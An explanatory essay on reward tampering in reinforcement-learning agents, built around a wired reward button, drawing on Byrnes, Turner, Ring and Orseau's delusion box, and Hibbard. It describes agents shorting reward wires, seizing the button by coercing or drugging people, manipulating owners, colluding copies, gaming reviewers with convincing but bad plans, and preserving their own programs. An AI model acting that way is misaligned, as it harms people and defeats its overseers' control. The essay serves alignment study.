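# Can an agent rationally hold that pressing a wired-up reward button is the best thing in the world?

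## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine by trial and reward. The machine, or *agent*, acts, receives a number, and changes in ways that tend to bring it higher numbers later. Software usually calculates the number, but a designer can instead have a person supply it with a button. Suppose a wire behind a wall connects a red button on the wall to the agent's computer. The agent's learning process receives a 1 when somebody presses the button and a 0 the rest of the time. The agent watches the button through a camera, has seen it pressed a fair number of times, and knows that there is a wire.

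Such an agent might come to want button presses. If it also worked out that joining two bare wires would deliver the 1s without anyone touching the button, would it want that too?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents (the problem of getting them to pursue what their designers intend), argued in 2025 that an agent with a reward button might not short the wire to bypass it. The agent could regard pressing the real, connected button as the best thing in the world. It would then think it bad to short the wire, because that would destroy the thing it prizes and change the agent until it no longer cared about the button. Byrnes added that this attitude is not a false belief, since it is an "ought" and not an "is", and that he did not think it unstable under reflection. He was replying to a reader who suspected that a slightly cleverer agent would look past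 the button to the wire. The exchange appears in the comments below *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, his critique of a proposal by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton.

The button mattered in training only because it was wired to the reward number. It is a further claim that the number must therefore matter to the agent. A reader may naturally assume this, and so suspect that an agent is making a mistake if it knows about the wiring and still prefers the press to the number. Most of the disagreement is about whether that assumption is right, which is hard to judge without some idea of how the agent makes choices.

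### How a model-based agent chooses

Byrnes's claim concerns *model-based* agents, which he describes in an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). Such an agent uses its past actions and observations to build a predictive model of the world, including itself. It uses the rewards it has received to estimate how much reward to expect in different situations, then takes the actions that look best by that estimate. Programmers deliberately make the model and the estimate separate structures in the computer's memory. *Model-free* agents lack this built-in separation. Whether they learn to plan ahead depends on the details of the network, so they may have no identifiable component that scores plans.

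Suppose a person has promised to press the red button if the agent writes a working app. The agent imagines writing the app, and its world model predicts that the app will run and the satisfied person will press the button. The agent's estimate gives this future a high score. The agent then imagines idling all afternoon. The world model predicts no press, and the estimate gives that future a low score. So the agent writes the app. If M(p) is the future the agent predicts for a plan p, and V(M(p)) is the score its estimate gives that future, the agent carries out the plan with the highest V(M(p)).

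After the agent executes the plan, a reward arrives or fails to arrive, and a learning rule (typically temporal-difference learning) adjusts V to bring its estimates closer to the actual outcome. Byrnes stresses this order in *Reward button alignment* (2025), his longest treatment of the button. The agent picks a plan by extrapolating from the world model and value estimates it has *at that moment*, and only executing the plan can correct them.

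The agent also learns about rewards only by receiving them, so it cannot look up the reward that an imagined future would earn. If it considers twisting the wires together, a good world model will predict that it would receive many 1s. That prediction is one more fact about the imagined future, along with the hole in the plaster and the button that no longer works. V then scores the future from these facts, but the agent has never received a reward from shorted wires that could have corrected V.

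### The reward function, the reward signal and the learned value function

The word "reward" has several meanings in ordinary talk, and the puzzle about the button is very hard to state until each meaning has its own name.

The *reward function* is the part of an agent's design that turns events into a number used for learning. In the scene, it gives 1 for a press and 0 for anything else, and is implemented by the button, the wire and a few lines of code. The programmers chose this function and could have coded any other.

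The *reward signal* is the number that actually arrives at the learning process, whatever caused it. On a normal day the signal matches the rule. With the wire cut, a press occurs and a 0 arrives. With the wire shorted, a 1 arrives and nobody has pressed anything. (One could quibble that the code's rule is really "1 for current in the wire", in which case the short circuit satisfies the rule to the letter. That only moves the break to a different place, between the press and the current. Either way the number has come loose from the event that the designers had in mind.)

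The *learned value function*, called V in the last few paragraphs, is the agent's trained estimate of how good a situation or plan is. It differs from the reward signal most obviously in timing. When the agent pictures a hand moving towards the button, V is already high while the reward signal is still 0. It also differs in what can change it. According to *Reward button alignment*, telling the agent that a reward button exists is not enough to make it want presses. The agent has to experience a few, because V changes when reward arrives. Accurate information about the button improves the world model but may not change V.

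The learned value function is only an approximation of the reward function. Training pushes the two towards agreement, but as Byrnes points out in the "Era of Experience" post, they differ in situations unlike those the agent has met. An agent that invents new plans will meet such situations constantly. For most plans this does little lasting harm, since the agent tries the plan, gets more or less reward than it expected, and improves its estimate. A plan to edit the reward function is different, because any correction would come after the edit had been made. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022), a chapter of his introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, Byrnes uses the term "inner alignment" for agreement between the learned value function's estimate of a plan and the reward the plan eventually brings, which the agent's design does not guarantee.

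"The agent maximises reward" has at least three readings. It could mean that the agent brings about the events the reward function favours, which here are button presses. It could mean that the agent raises the number it receives as reward, by whatever route. Or it could mean that the agent does whatever its learned value function scores highest. This last reading is true of a model-based agent almost by definition, but it leaves open what the value function will score highest. While the wire is intact and the button works, all three readings predict much the same behaviour, so an observer could watch the agent earn its presses for months without learning which one fits best.

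### Shorting the wire and seizing the button

The readings differ on short-circuiting. *Short-circuiting* means producing the reward signal through the wire without the button being pressed. A *wired-up button* is a physical button connected to the agent's reward signal so that pressing it changes the signal. Once the wire is shorted, the signal stays at 1 whether or not the button is pressed. The button can still be pressed, but it is no longer wired-up. This explains how an agent could count the short circuit as a loss, even a disaster, while correctly predicting that it would bring more 1s than any number of presses.

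*Seizing the button* means taking control of who presses the real button, and when, while leaving its wiring intact. Every reward of 1 still comes from a real press, as the designers intended, but they no longer control when the presses happen. An agent that hates the idea of tampering with the wire may still find this plan excellent, and *Reward button alignment* predicts that a sufficiently capable agent would do something like it. The agent might force people to press the button repeatedly, drug them into wanting to, or build a robot to do it, and it might well get rid of anybody who could interfere. Byrnes calls steering an AI with such a button a terrible plan. He was less definite in the 2021 essay, which says that a robot with a remote-control reward button might or might not want to grab the remote. The later, firmer forecast applies to an agent whose trainers have deliberately taught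 it to want presses, by letting it see each one and by keeping competing sources of reward small. He still leaves open exactly what the agent would do with the button once it had power, because nobody can confidently predict how a learned value function will generalize to new situations.

Refusing the short circuit is therefore not evidence that an agent behaves well in general. It is some evidence about what the agent values, and an agent that values presses of a real button can pursue them ruthlessly.

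*Tampering* covers short-circuiting, deceiving one's own senses, and rewriting one's own reward function or value function. In the scene, the agent could hang a photograph of a pressed button in front of its camera. It could change the line of code so that the reward function returns 1 for everything. Or it could edit only its learned value function, until a blank wall scored as high as a press. These acts interfere with different parts of the machinery, and an agent might have different reasons for avoiding each. Seizing the button is not tampering, because it leaves the machinery unchanged.

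Tampering aimed at the reward signal is usually called *wireheading* in the literature, a word that goes back to experiments with electrodes in rats' brains. Writers define it differently. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use it for an agent shortcutting its reward sensor to get maximum reward, which is very nearly the short circuit behind the wall, and they hold that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to do this. Others use it for any deliberate editing of an agent's motives or perceptions that makes its goals easier to reach, which would include putting the photograph over the camera. Byrnes often uses it for a desire rather than an act. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, the wish for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which more reward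 is all the agent cares about in the universe. On his account, wanting the button pressed is not in itself a wireheading motive, even though each press brings reward. Two people can therefore agree about what the agent in the scene will do and still disagree about whether to call it a wireheader.

### Four questions in one

Deciding whether an agent can *rationally* hold that pressing a wired-up button is the best thing in the world involves answering at least four separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

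**By what standard does the agent score the short circuit?** Suppose people press the button ten times a day, and a shorted wire would deliver a 1 every second, or 86,400 a day. If the agent scores by the 1s that arrive, the short circuit scores 8,640 times higher than the button. It scores nothing if the agent counts presses of a wired-up button, because it leaves no such button to press. Both standards fit the agent's history equally well, since every 1 it has received came with a press. The learned value function does the scoring, but that alone doesn't tell us which standard it resembles, or whether greater intelligence would push it from one towards the other.

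**Can the agent's judgement be false?** An *is-belief* represents how things are and is mistaken if they are otherwise. The agent's belief that a wire runs behind the wall is an is-belief, and a look behind the plaster could refute it. An *ought-judgement* is a judgement that something is good or should be done, such as the judgement that pressing the button is the best thing in the world. Byrnes classifies the agent's attitude as an ought-judgement, and if he is right, showing the agent a wiring diagram will not correct it. The judgement might still be wrong in some other way, or it might depend on an is-belief that could be false.

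**Can a final value like this one be irrational?** A *final value* is something valued for its own sake and not as a means. The agent writes the app as a means to the press, but the press, as Byrnes describes it, is not a means to anything. *Reward button alignment* reprints an extreme example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI's final goal is that a certain red button stay unpressed. Bostrom remarks that the button could be an inert lump of Play-Doh, since the AI objects to the press itself and not to anything the press would cause. Our agent also cares about the press for its own sake, but wants it only if the button has a live wire behind it. That is coherent as far as it goes, because the wire can be part of what the agent values without the number in the wire being the reason it values it. A critic may grant that nothing here is false and still object that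 nobody in their right mind would care about such a thing above all else. Philosophers have long disputed whether a final value can be criticised as irrational in this way, or whether only an agent's choice of means and the consistency of its aims can be.

**Would the agent keep the value if it could rewrite itself?** A value has *reflective stability* if an agent that holds it would keep it after coming to understand itself and gaining the ability to change itself. The agent on the far side of the wall so far has only part of that understanding, since it knows about the wire. Suppose it also learned exactly how a run of early presses had shaped its learned value function, and then gained write access to its own code. It could keep its love of the button, replace it with a value that is easier to satisfy, or delete it as an accident of training. It would have to choose by some standard, and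 the only standard it has when it chooses is the value it is evaluating.

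## A reward button on the wall: how an agent comes to prefer the press to the short circuit

The argument about the red button began with a hypothetical pill, in the comments below *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A reader observed that people cheat their own reward systems in some matters and refuse to in others. For example, a mathematician would probably turn down a pill that made her feel as if she had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The reader reasoned that since people learn from reward and imitation, some ordinary mixture of learning methods must be able to produce that refusal, and asked Byrnes what it could be.

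Byrnes answered that the human brain has no innate reward for solving the Riemann hypothesis. He guessed that mathematicians want to solve it because they expect it to satisfy two innate drives, curiosity and the wish to be liked or admired. The mathematician, he said, would gladly take a pill that led her to figure out something important to her and enjoy people's admiration for it, even if it wasn't the Riemann hypothesis. She would refuse a pill that planted a false memory of the proof, since it offers neither of the things she wants. She would also refuse a pill that merely produced the same good feeling, because that sounds like cocaine. This last pill resembles the short circuit in that she knows it would deliver the reward but doesn't want it.

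The reader took this to mean that people care what happens in a future, even when they expect to feel the same either way. Suppose one button makes a rabbit vanish painlessly and another makes it vanish painfully, and each also gives you a pill that erases your memory of the event. You still care which one you press, though you will feel the same afterwards. The reader doubted that reinforcement learning could teach an agent to choose like this. The reader thought that by itself it could only teach the agent to care about its reward, and that any concern for the world would have to come from another source, such as evolution or culture.

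Byrnes disagreed. He wrote that the kind of agent he has in mind tends to want noticeable things in the real world that have usually come just before the reward signal, rather than the signal itself, "at least, not primarily". He regards this as the default result of temporal-difference learning that has been set up properly, and he used the red button as his example. The agent in his example understands how the button works. He imagined it as a tinkerer that keeps a stock of such buttons at home and regularly wires them up for its own projects.

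The reader reasoned that because people refuse cocaine, learning from reward within one lifetime can't fully explain human motivation. Byrnes, who thinks the human brain is a reinforcement learner, concluded from the same fact that reinforcement learning doesn't make a creature want cocaine. The refusal fits both views, so the argument for Byrnes's view has to rest on how reinforcement learning works.

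### Why the press gets the credit

When a reward arrives, the agent sees the wall and a person's hand, hears a fan, and may be thinking about the app it has just finished. The learning rule has to choose what to give a higher estimated value, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. The wall was also there during all the hours when no reward came, and each of those hours lowers its estimated value. The press happens just before every reward and at no other time, so its estimated value keeps rising.

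*Reward button alignment* turns this into a training procedure. The trainers first let the agent learn about the world, for instance from videos in a sealed-off environment, so that it has a good general understanding before it encounters the button. They make other sources of reward, such as a curiosity drive, much weaker than the button, or switch them off and reset the value function to zero. Then they press the button a few times in view of the agent's camera. After that, they press it whenever they have promised to, so that the agent learns to trust them. The agent keeps learning throughout, and its values are never frozen.

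The agent may need only a few presses to learn to want more. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed millions of rewards to become very good at Go, but Byrnes considers this a limitation of AlphaZero and not of reinforcement learning in general. Someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table for next week and work out which bus to take around the roadworks. They learned from the meal that the food is worth having, and the rest of the plan requires only ordinary knowledge of the world. Similarly, the agent only has to learn from the button that a press is good, because it already knows how to write apps and please customers.

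Byrnes describes this as inner alignment on "easy mode". A press is a single visible event that comes immediately before the reward. If the trainers wanted the agent to value being helpful, there would be no such event, and credit for the reward could go to many things that only accompany helpfulness.

Byrnes uses a trip to a candy store to explain how liking presses affects the way an agent scores plans. Thinking of going to the store makes a person think of eating candy. That second thought is attractive because eating candy has tended to come just before reward, so the trip seems like a good idea. The person doesn't have to predict how they will feel later. Byrnes says such predictions can enter into a decision, but only as one more thought that may seem good or bad at the moment of choosing.

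### Three presses and one short circuit

Some invented numbers show what this implies for the wire. They are only an illustration, and Byrnes gives no such figures. Let V be the agent's estimate of how good a certain kind of event is, and let r be the reward that follows when the event happens. V starts at 0. After each occurrence the agent moves it halfway towards r:

V becomes V + 0.5(r − V)

The difference r − V is the *prediction error*, the amount by which the reward exceeded the agent's estimate. It shrinks as the estimate improves. The 0.5 is the *learning rate*, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. This rule is a simplified version of temporal-difference learning, which also adds to r the estimated value of whatever happens next.

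| What happens | Reward r | V of that event before | V of that event after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second press | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third press | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| First short circuit, by accident | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Stop after the third press, before the accident. The agent scores a plan by adding up the values of the events in it. If it writes three apps and earns three presses, the plan scores 3 × 0.875 = 2.625. If it breaks open the wall and shorts the wire, a reward of 10 will arrive. The agent's world model predicts the 10 correctly, but the plan contains no press and nothing else that the agent has learned to value, so it scores 0. (A critic can attack that 0, since current in the wire also came before every reward and a cleverer agent might have learned to value the current.)

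The agent prefers to avoid the short circuit. Suppose it considers earning one press in the morning and shorting the wire at noon. Nobody will press a button that no longer does anything, so this plan scores 0.875, which is 1.75 less than leaving the wire alone. An agent that counts the loss of the button in this way has a reason to guard the wire. Byrnes makes the same comparison, with much more at stake, when he remarks that the short circuit would destroy the best thing in the world.

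Now a mouse gnaws through the insulation and the bare wires touch. A reward of 10 arrives, and the agent's estimate for a short circuit rises from 0 to 5. The next time the agent compares its plans, the short circuit scores 5 and the three presses still score 2.625. The agent now prefers the short circuit, although it has learned nothing new about the wiring and already knew about the reward of 10.

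With these numbers the agent could still recover, because a plan with six presses would score 5.25 and beat one short circuit. But a second short circuit would raise the estimate to 7.5 and a third to 8.75, while the value of a press can never rise above 1. Each short circuit the agent experiences makes another more likely, which is why Byrnes agrees with the reader that wireheading is an attractor, a state an agent tends to stay in once it gets there.

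### Judging the wire before the first try

Byrnes denies that knowing about the attractor is enough to pull the agent in. The agent judges its first short circuit using the value function it has before trying it. He compares the short circuit to addictive drugs, and doubts that anyone can get hooked on them just by deeply understanding how they work.

The agent may even be able to predict that one short circuit would raise its estimate to 5 and that it would then neglect the button. Predicting this doesn't make the short circuit score 5 today. The agent still cares about presses, so it has reason to avoid a future in which it has stopped caring about them. Byrnes calls this change brainwashing and points to a related design in the formal literature, the observation-utility agent, which also judges possible futures by its present standard.

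Byrnes compares both the button and the short circuit to drugs. In *Reward button alignment*, the button is the drug, and a few hits leave the agent wanting more. In the exchange with the reader, the short circuit is the drug, and the agent stays away from it. The two comparisons are consistent because the agent's attitude depends on whether it has had the experience. It has experienced button presses but never a short circuit, so it judges the short circuit as a person who has never taken heroin might judge heroin.

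All this depends on how the designers built the agent's planner. If the planner just added up the rewards that the world model predicts, without consulting a learned value function, the agent would give the short circuit a score of 10 and choose it. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* suggested that a standard model-based agent would simply maximise reward. Byrnes was inclined to disagree, though he wasn't sure what "standard" meant. He expects advanced agents of this kind to understand how their own values can change and to prefer keeping them. Asked in effect whether the agent would want reward for its own sake as well as button presses, he said that it probably wouldn't, but that he couldn't rule it out.

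He is also modest about the wire, saying only that the agent *won't necessarily* want to short it. The worked example is enough to support this claim, since it describes one possible agent that doesn't want to. It gives no estimate of how often real training would produce such an agent.

The refusal is also fragile because the agent has to avoid the short circuit every time, and a single exception may be enough to end its attachment to the button. An agent that tries unfamiliar actions out of curiosity is at greater risk. Byrnes's recipe weakens or removes the curiosity drive so that it can't outweigh the button, which should also make the agent less likely to discover the short circuit by accident. The recipe doesn't stop mice from shorting the wire, or a person from doing so on purpose.

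### What the agent would do for a press

In the worked example, honest work on three apps scores 2.625, while a plan to take control of the button and have it pressed a thousand times scores 875. The agent needs no new value to prefer the second plan. Experience will not change that preference afterwards, because each of the thousand presses brings a reward of 1.

The "Era of Experience" post names two ways an agent can go wrong. *Specification gaming* occurs when the reward function rewards behaviour that the programmers didn't want. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the learned value function departs from the reward function in unfamiliar situations. Seizing the button is specification gaming. Byrnes classes the refusal to short the wire as goal misgeneralization, which is a surprising name for behaviour the programmers would welcome. The name fits if the reward function is whatever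 the circuit actually rewards. If it is the rule the programmers had in mind, 1 for a press and 0 for anything else, the agent has learned it correctly.

Besides the coercion and drugging already described, *Reward button alignment* considers an agent that builds more reward buttons, each connected back to itself. This plan falls somewhere between seizing the button and tampering. Every reward would still follow a real press of a wired-up button, but the agent would have altered its own reward machinery to get extra rewards. Byrnes thinks an agent might or might not do this. He also imagines it trying to "domesticate" human beings into a species of enthusiastic button-pressers. Whatever it chose, its aims would conflict with human power in the long run, because people with power could destroy reward buttons.

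Until the agent is capable of such things, its owner could get a lot of work out of it. Byrnes sketches an offer in which the owner gives the agent an account with $100,000 of seed capital and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from it. He will wait a year before pressing, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other "funny business". The agent doesn't have to care about the law to avoid crimes, since it wants the press and knows it won't get it if a crime is discovered. Byrnes concedes that an AI able to earn $1 billion unaided could probably also find a way to manipulate its owner, and suggests starting with something smaller.

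The arrangement is much weaker where the owner can't tell good work from bad. If the owner promises a press for a sound plan to align more powerful AI, the agent has a reason to produce a plan that convinces the owner, even if the plan wouldn't work. Experts still disagree about what a good plan would look like. Setting two copies of the agent to debate each other might help, but both would gain from getting hold of the buttons and could cooperate to do so. Byrnes recommends discarding this whole line of thinking, which he analysed partly because he expects people to be tempted by it.

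### Turner's agent, which avoids the button

Three years earlier, the alignment researcher Alex Turner had described an agent that doesn't want its reward button pressed. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a trainer presses a button each time the agent puts trash in a trash can. The rewards strengthen whatever computations led the agent to do so, and over time it comes to care about trash being put away. Later, when it is intelligent enough to understand the button and has the chance to press it, it leaves the button alone because it foresees that pressing would train it to care about the button and stop dealing with the trash.

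A commenter asked Byrnes how his story, in which the agent prizes the button, could be compatible with Turner's, in which the agent shuns it. Byrnes replied that they probably had different kinds of agent in mind, since he was writing about model-based agents and took Turner to be thinking mostly of model-free methods. He also said that Turner was arguing against the view that every sufficiently advanced agent must want its reward button pressed, while he himself was arguing that trainers who want such an agent can produce one by following his recipe. Byrnes thinks both arguments are correct. They are consistent, because trainers wouldn't need a recipe if every advanced agent inevitably came to want the button pressed.

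The worked example fits Turner's agent too, with one change. If the button is hidden from the agent and someone presses it three times, each time just after trash lands in the can, the value of putting trash away rises to 0.875 and the value of a press stays at 0. When the agent eventually discovers the button, a plan to press it a hundred times scores 0, so the agent would prefer to put trash away if it couldn't do both. The wiring and the rewards are the same as before, and the only difference is what the agent could perceive just before each reward. Turner accordingly allows that an agent that stumbles on the button early in training might come to value pressing it.

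Turner's agent avoids the button for the same reason that Byrnes's agent avoids the wire. Each foresees that the act would bring reward but would also replace what it now cares about. They differ in what the rewards have taught them to care about, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use them. Turner's agent wants the task done, while Byrnes's agent does the task only to get the button pressed and would skip it if it could have the press anyway.

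Byrnes agrees that an agent of the second kind would be far better, other things being equal, and he describes a way to aim for one. After the agent sends an email, the trainers pause the agent, read the email, choose a score, and restart the agent with the reward going straight to its learning process. The agent doesn't see a hand moving towards a button or a disapproving face, so the credit goes to sending a good email.

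Byrnes doesn't trust this arrangement either. In *Self-dialogue*, his debate between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist opens by predicting an AI that wants reward itself or wants to force people to provide it. When he summarizes the dialogue in the comments below *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes stresses a different danger, which is that trainers can only reward what they notice. An agent rewarded for completing tasks may therefore learn to value *seeming* to complete them, and one punished for misbehaving may learn that getting caught is what's bad. Hiding the button keeps the agent from fixating on the press, but it doesn't ensure that the agent credits the reward to what the trainers hoped it would.

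### Values only loosely tied to the press

The same uncertainty about credit may also be a problem for Byrnes's agent. Another commenter on *Reward button alignment* noted that people addicted to drugs often have odd wishes about their own desires. Some want to stop wanting the drug, and others want to find a better one. An AI that had experienced the button might likewise see its new desire as foreign to its other goals and work to remove it. Or the desire might survive in a strange form, and the AI might seek the state of mind a press causes, push that state further than any press could, or try to reshape the world around ideas that had merely tended to come up when somebody pressed the button.

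Byrnes argued that people want to stop wanting a drug because they have many other innate drives that compete with it. His recipe removes those competing drives. He compared the result to clinical depression, in which music, friends and curiosity lose their appeal, except that one thing would remain strongly attractive.

As for the strange forms, Byrnes thought the commenter was picturing a system that people train once and then release, whereas his agent keeps learning. If it acts on an odd idea of what was good about the presses, no reward follows and the idea loses its appeal. Suppose the trainers always smiled as they pressed, and the agent came to value smiles at 0.6. It tells a joke and people smile, but it gets no reward. If each unrewarded joke halves the value, it falls to 0.3 after the first and 0.075 after the third. Byrnes expects the agent to need only a few such failures to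 learn that nothing but an actual press brings the reward.

This is a good reply for mistakes the agent can recover from, but it is weaker for the more exotic items on the commenter's list. An agent that puts its own mind into some new state may alter the parts that would have registered disappointment. Byrnes lists irreversible actions and deliberate avoidance as the two cases where learning from experience can't be relied on to fix a bad generalization. He accepts that his agent might try to modify itself or hack into its reward channel, and he assumes that physical security and cybersecurity will prevent this for as long as the scheme lasts.

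The reply also creates a problem with the wire, because continuous learning moves the agent's values towards whatever actually brings reward. It would remove a taste for smiles, which bring nothing, but strengthen a taste for short circuits, which bring 10. The agent keeps preferring the press only because it deliberately avoids trying the short circuit. Byrnes therefore needs experience to correct the agent's other misconceptions about the button while leaving this preference alone. That is possible, since smiles are harmless to test and the agent has a reason not to test the wire, but the learning process that corrects the agent's other values does not support this one.

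A reader who liked the proposal and thought it would probably work raised a further doubt. The full temporal-difference rule adds in the value of whatever comes next, so credit also passes back from the press to earlier events, such as a hand moving towards the button. With the numbers used above, and no discount for delay, the hand would have a value of 0 after the first press, 0.25 after the second and 0.5 after the third. With more presses, the credit would spread to the person crossing the room, and perhaps to general advantages like having more knowledge or resources. The reader wondered whether an agent reflecting on its values would endorse only the presses, or would also endorse some of these earlier signs of a press for their own sake. While the button works normally, the update rule gives the hand the same value of 0.5 whether the agent treats the hand only as a sign that a press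 is coming or has begun to like the hand itself.

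## The delusion box: agents that maximise a signal and agents that judge the world

If a designer stipulates what an agent maximises, we can calculate whether it would short the wire without first asking what reward teaches it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau did this for four kinds of agent, all variants of AIXI. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable world consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No computer could run it, but it is useful here because its choices cannot be blamed on poor reasoning.

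Ring and Orseau imagined a device, the *delusion box*, between the agent and the world. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program, which the box runs on the world's response before passing the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that turns any observation into any other. Since the reward is part of the observation, the box could have the same effect as the photograph over the camera, the short circuit behind the wall, or both.

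*Delusion Box*, a short reference entry on the idea, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it through that channel. The box made it possible to say when an agent would take control in this way.

### When the box is worth using

Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest behaviour in a world that contains the box. The clearest version of the argument is the one the computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave a year later in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012).

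Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent can set its reward to 1 at every step. If not, the attempt earns at least 0. Trying to use the box is therefore worth at least P.

Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent earns r. If it doesn't, the agent earns at most 1. Honest behaviour is therefore worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent is certain to prefer the box when

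P > rP + (1 − P)

Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, and so

P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest behaviour earns 0.6 on average, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.75, the box is worth at least 0.75 and honesty at most 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. At P = 0.70, these bounds are 0.70 and 0.72, so they no longer show that the box is worth more.

The threshold favours honesty, because it assumes that an honest agent would get a perfect reward of 1 in a world without the box. If the agent expects to get 0.6 there too, its expected reward from honesty is 0.6 whatever P is, and the box is the better choice once P exceeds 0.6. Agents that already do well need a higher P before they choose the box, and with r at 0.9 the threshold rises to about 0.91. But a higher threshold only delays that choice, since, as Hibbard points out, an agent that explores its environment can push P as close to 1 as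 it likes. The agent with the red button already knows that there is a wire, so its P starts high.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box even more readily. It gets a payoff of 1 for reaching its goal, halved for every step it has to wait, and it judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations alone. Suppose the goal is to see a button press, which takes ten steps without the box and three with it. Working without the box is worth at most 1/1,024 and using it is worth at least P/8, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 1/128, which is less than one per cent.

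A third agent, which tries to predict its next observation, programs the box to produce something monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box. It wants observations that rule out possible worlds, and observations it writes itself give it no information about the world beyond the box.

Using the box does not make an agent harmless. The reward-maximising agent has to falsify only its reward and can still observe everything else accurately, so it keeps its ability to reason and plan. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives a reward of 0. Since the box already fixes the reward-maximiser's reward at 1, it can gain more only by receiving that reward for longer, so its best policy is the same as that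 of an agent that cares only about preserving its original program.

Ring and Orseau present their results as statements backed by arguments, and they reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for stricter work. The result for the reward-maximiser is still hard to dispute, because the agent's utility at each moment is the reward it receives. This agent is the planner from the previous section, which just adds up the rewards its world model predicts. For such an agent, pressing the button is only a means to reward, and more intelligence can only help it find a better one. The calculation doesn't address whether training with a button would produce such an agent.

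### Scoring the predicted world

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) objects that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not the goal people have. Dewey's alternative begins with the *observation-utility agent*. Its designer gives it a utility function that scores whole histories of actions and observations. The agent predicts the history each plan would produce and uses the function to score it. Byrnes compared his own agent to this design.

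Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) explains why this makes a difference. A reward-maximiser treats the device that issues its reward as part of the world, and predicts what number the device will output after each plan. An observation-utility agent scores each predicted future with its current utility function. It uses that function even when the plan is to rewrite the function so that it always returns the maximum. If the current function counts button presses, a future with maximum scores but no presses gets a 0.

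The label "observation-utility" guarantees very little on its own. A designer could write a utility function that adds up the rewards in the history, and the agent would then behave exactly like the reward-maximiser. Any agent can be described this way, with a function that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent does what it would have done anyway and 0 to all others. So the agent's behaviour depends on which function the designer chooses. A function that counts camera images of a press makes an agent much like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which will hang up the photograph. To discount the photograph, the function has to take into account that the agent hung it there.

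Hibbard proposed that an agent should judge the world using its model of it, and he used his dogs as an example. As he wrote, they were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them he believed they were resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judged that they were reasonably happy. Since he couldn't observe them at that moment, he based this judgement on a mental model that earlier observations had helped to build. If he watched a film that evening, he would see things that weren't happening, but he would recognise them as make-believe and his beliefs about the dogs wouldn't change.

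An agent with a *model-based utility function* does this in two steps. It infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the states that the model describes. Since the agent is usually unsure which state is the real one, it takes an average weighted by probability. If h is the history and z is a possible sequence of hidden states, then

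u(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(h, z)

where the sum runs over all the possible sequences z. For an agent that values a real press at 1 and everything else at 0, this comes to the probability that somebody really pressed the button, given all that the agent has seen and done. A picture of a press normally raises that probability. A picture that the agent itself taped over the lens doesn't.

Hibbard demonstrated the idea in a miniature world of three on-off variables that run through a repeating cycle. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. At each step there is a 1% chance that the cycle slips. The agent can also overwrite its observations with any values, which is Hibbard's simple version of the delusion box. If it did, it would have to guess the third variable from memory, and the chance of 50 steps without a slip is only 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The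 agent predicts that it would match the third variable less often, so it does not overwrite its observations.

The agent's refusal here depends on its need for information. Hibbard accepts that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would see no extra value in continuing to observe it. Similarly, if a timer were certain to press the button at noon every day, the agent would neither gain nor lose anything from the photograph. Usually it does lose something, because with its camera blocked it can't tell whether its customer is on the way to the button or has gone home.

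The table shows how the different standards would score three events in the red-button scene, assuming that the reward arrives through the wire rather than the camera and that the short circuit lasts just long enough to deliver a single 1.

| What the agent scores | Honest press | Photograph of a press | Short circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Presses shown by the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 |
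| Camera images together with its own actions, using a function that discounts faked ones | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real presses of the wired-up button, according to its world model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who tested these agents only with the photograph could not tell the one that wants the signal from the one that wants real presses. If the only test were the short circuit, the agent that wants pictures of presses would pass along with the one that wants real presses.

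### When nobody can write the utility function down

Somebody has to specify the utility function of Hibbard's agent, which Demski's essay treats as the harder part of the wireheading problem. A designer who can't write down what people value has to give the agent some pointer to it, such as human feedback, and the agent may then have a reason to interfere with the channel that carries that information. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong traced some of this trouble to the fact that an agent learning values, unlike one learning facts, already has some of what it is trying to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that the agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process.

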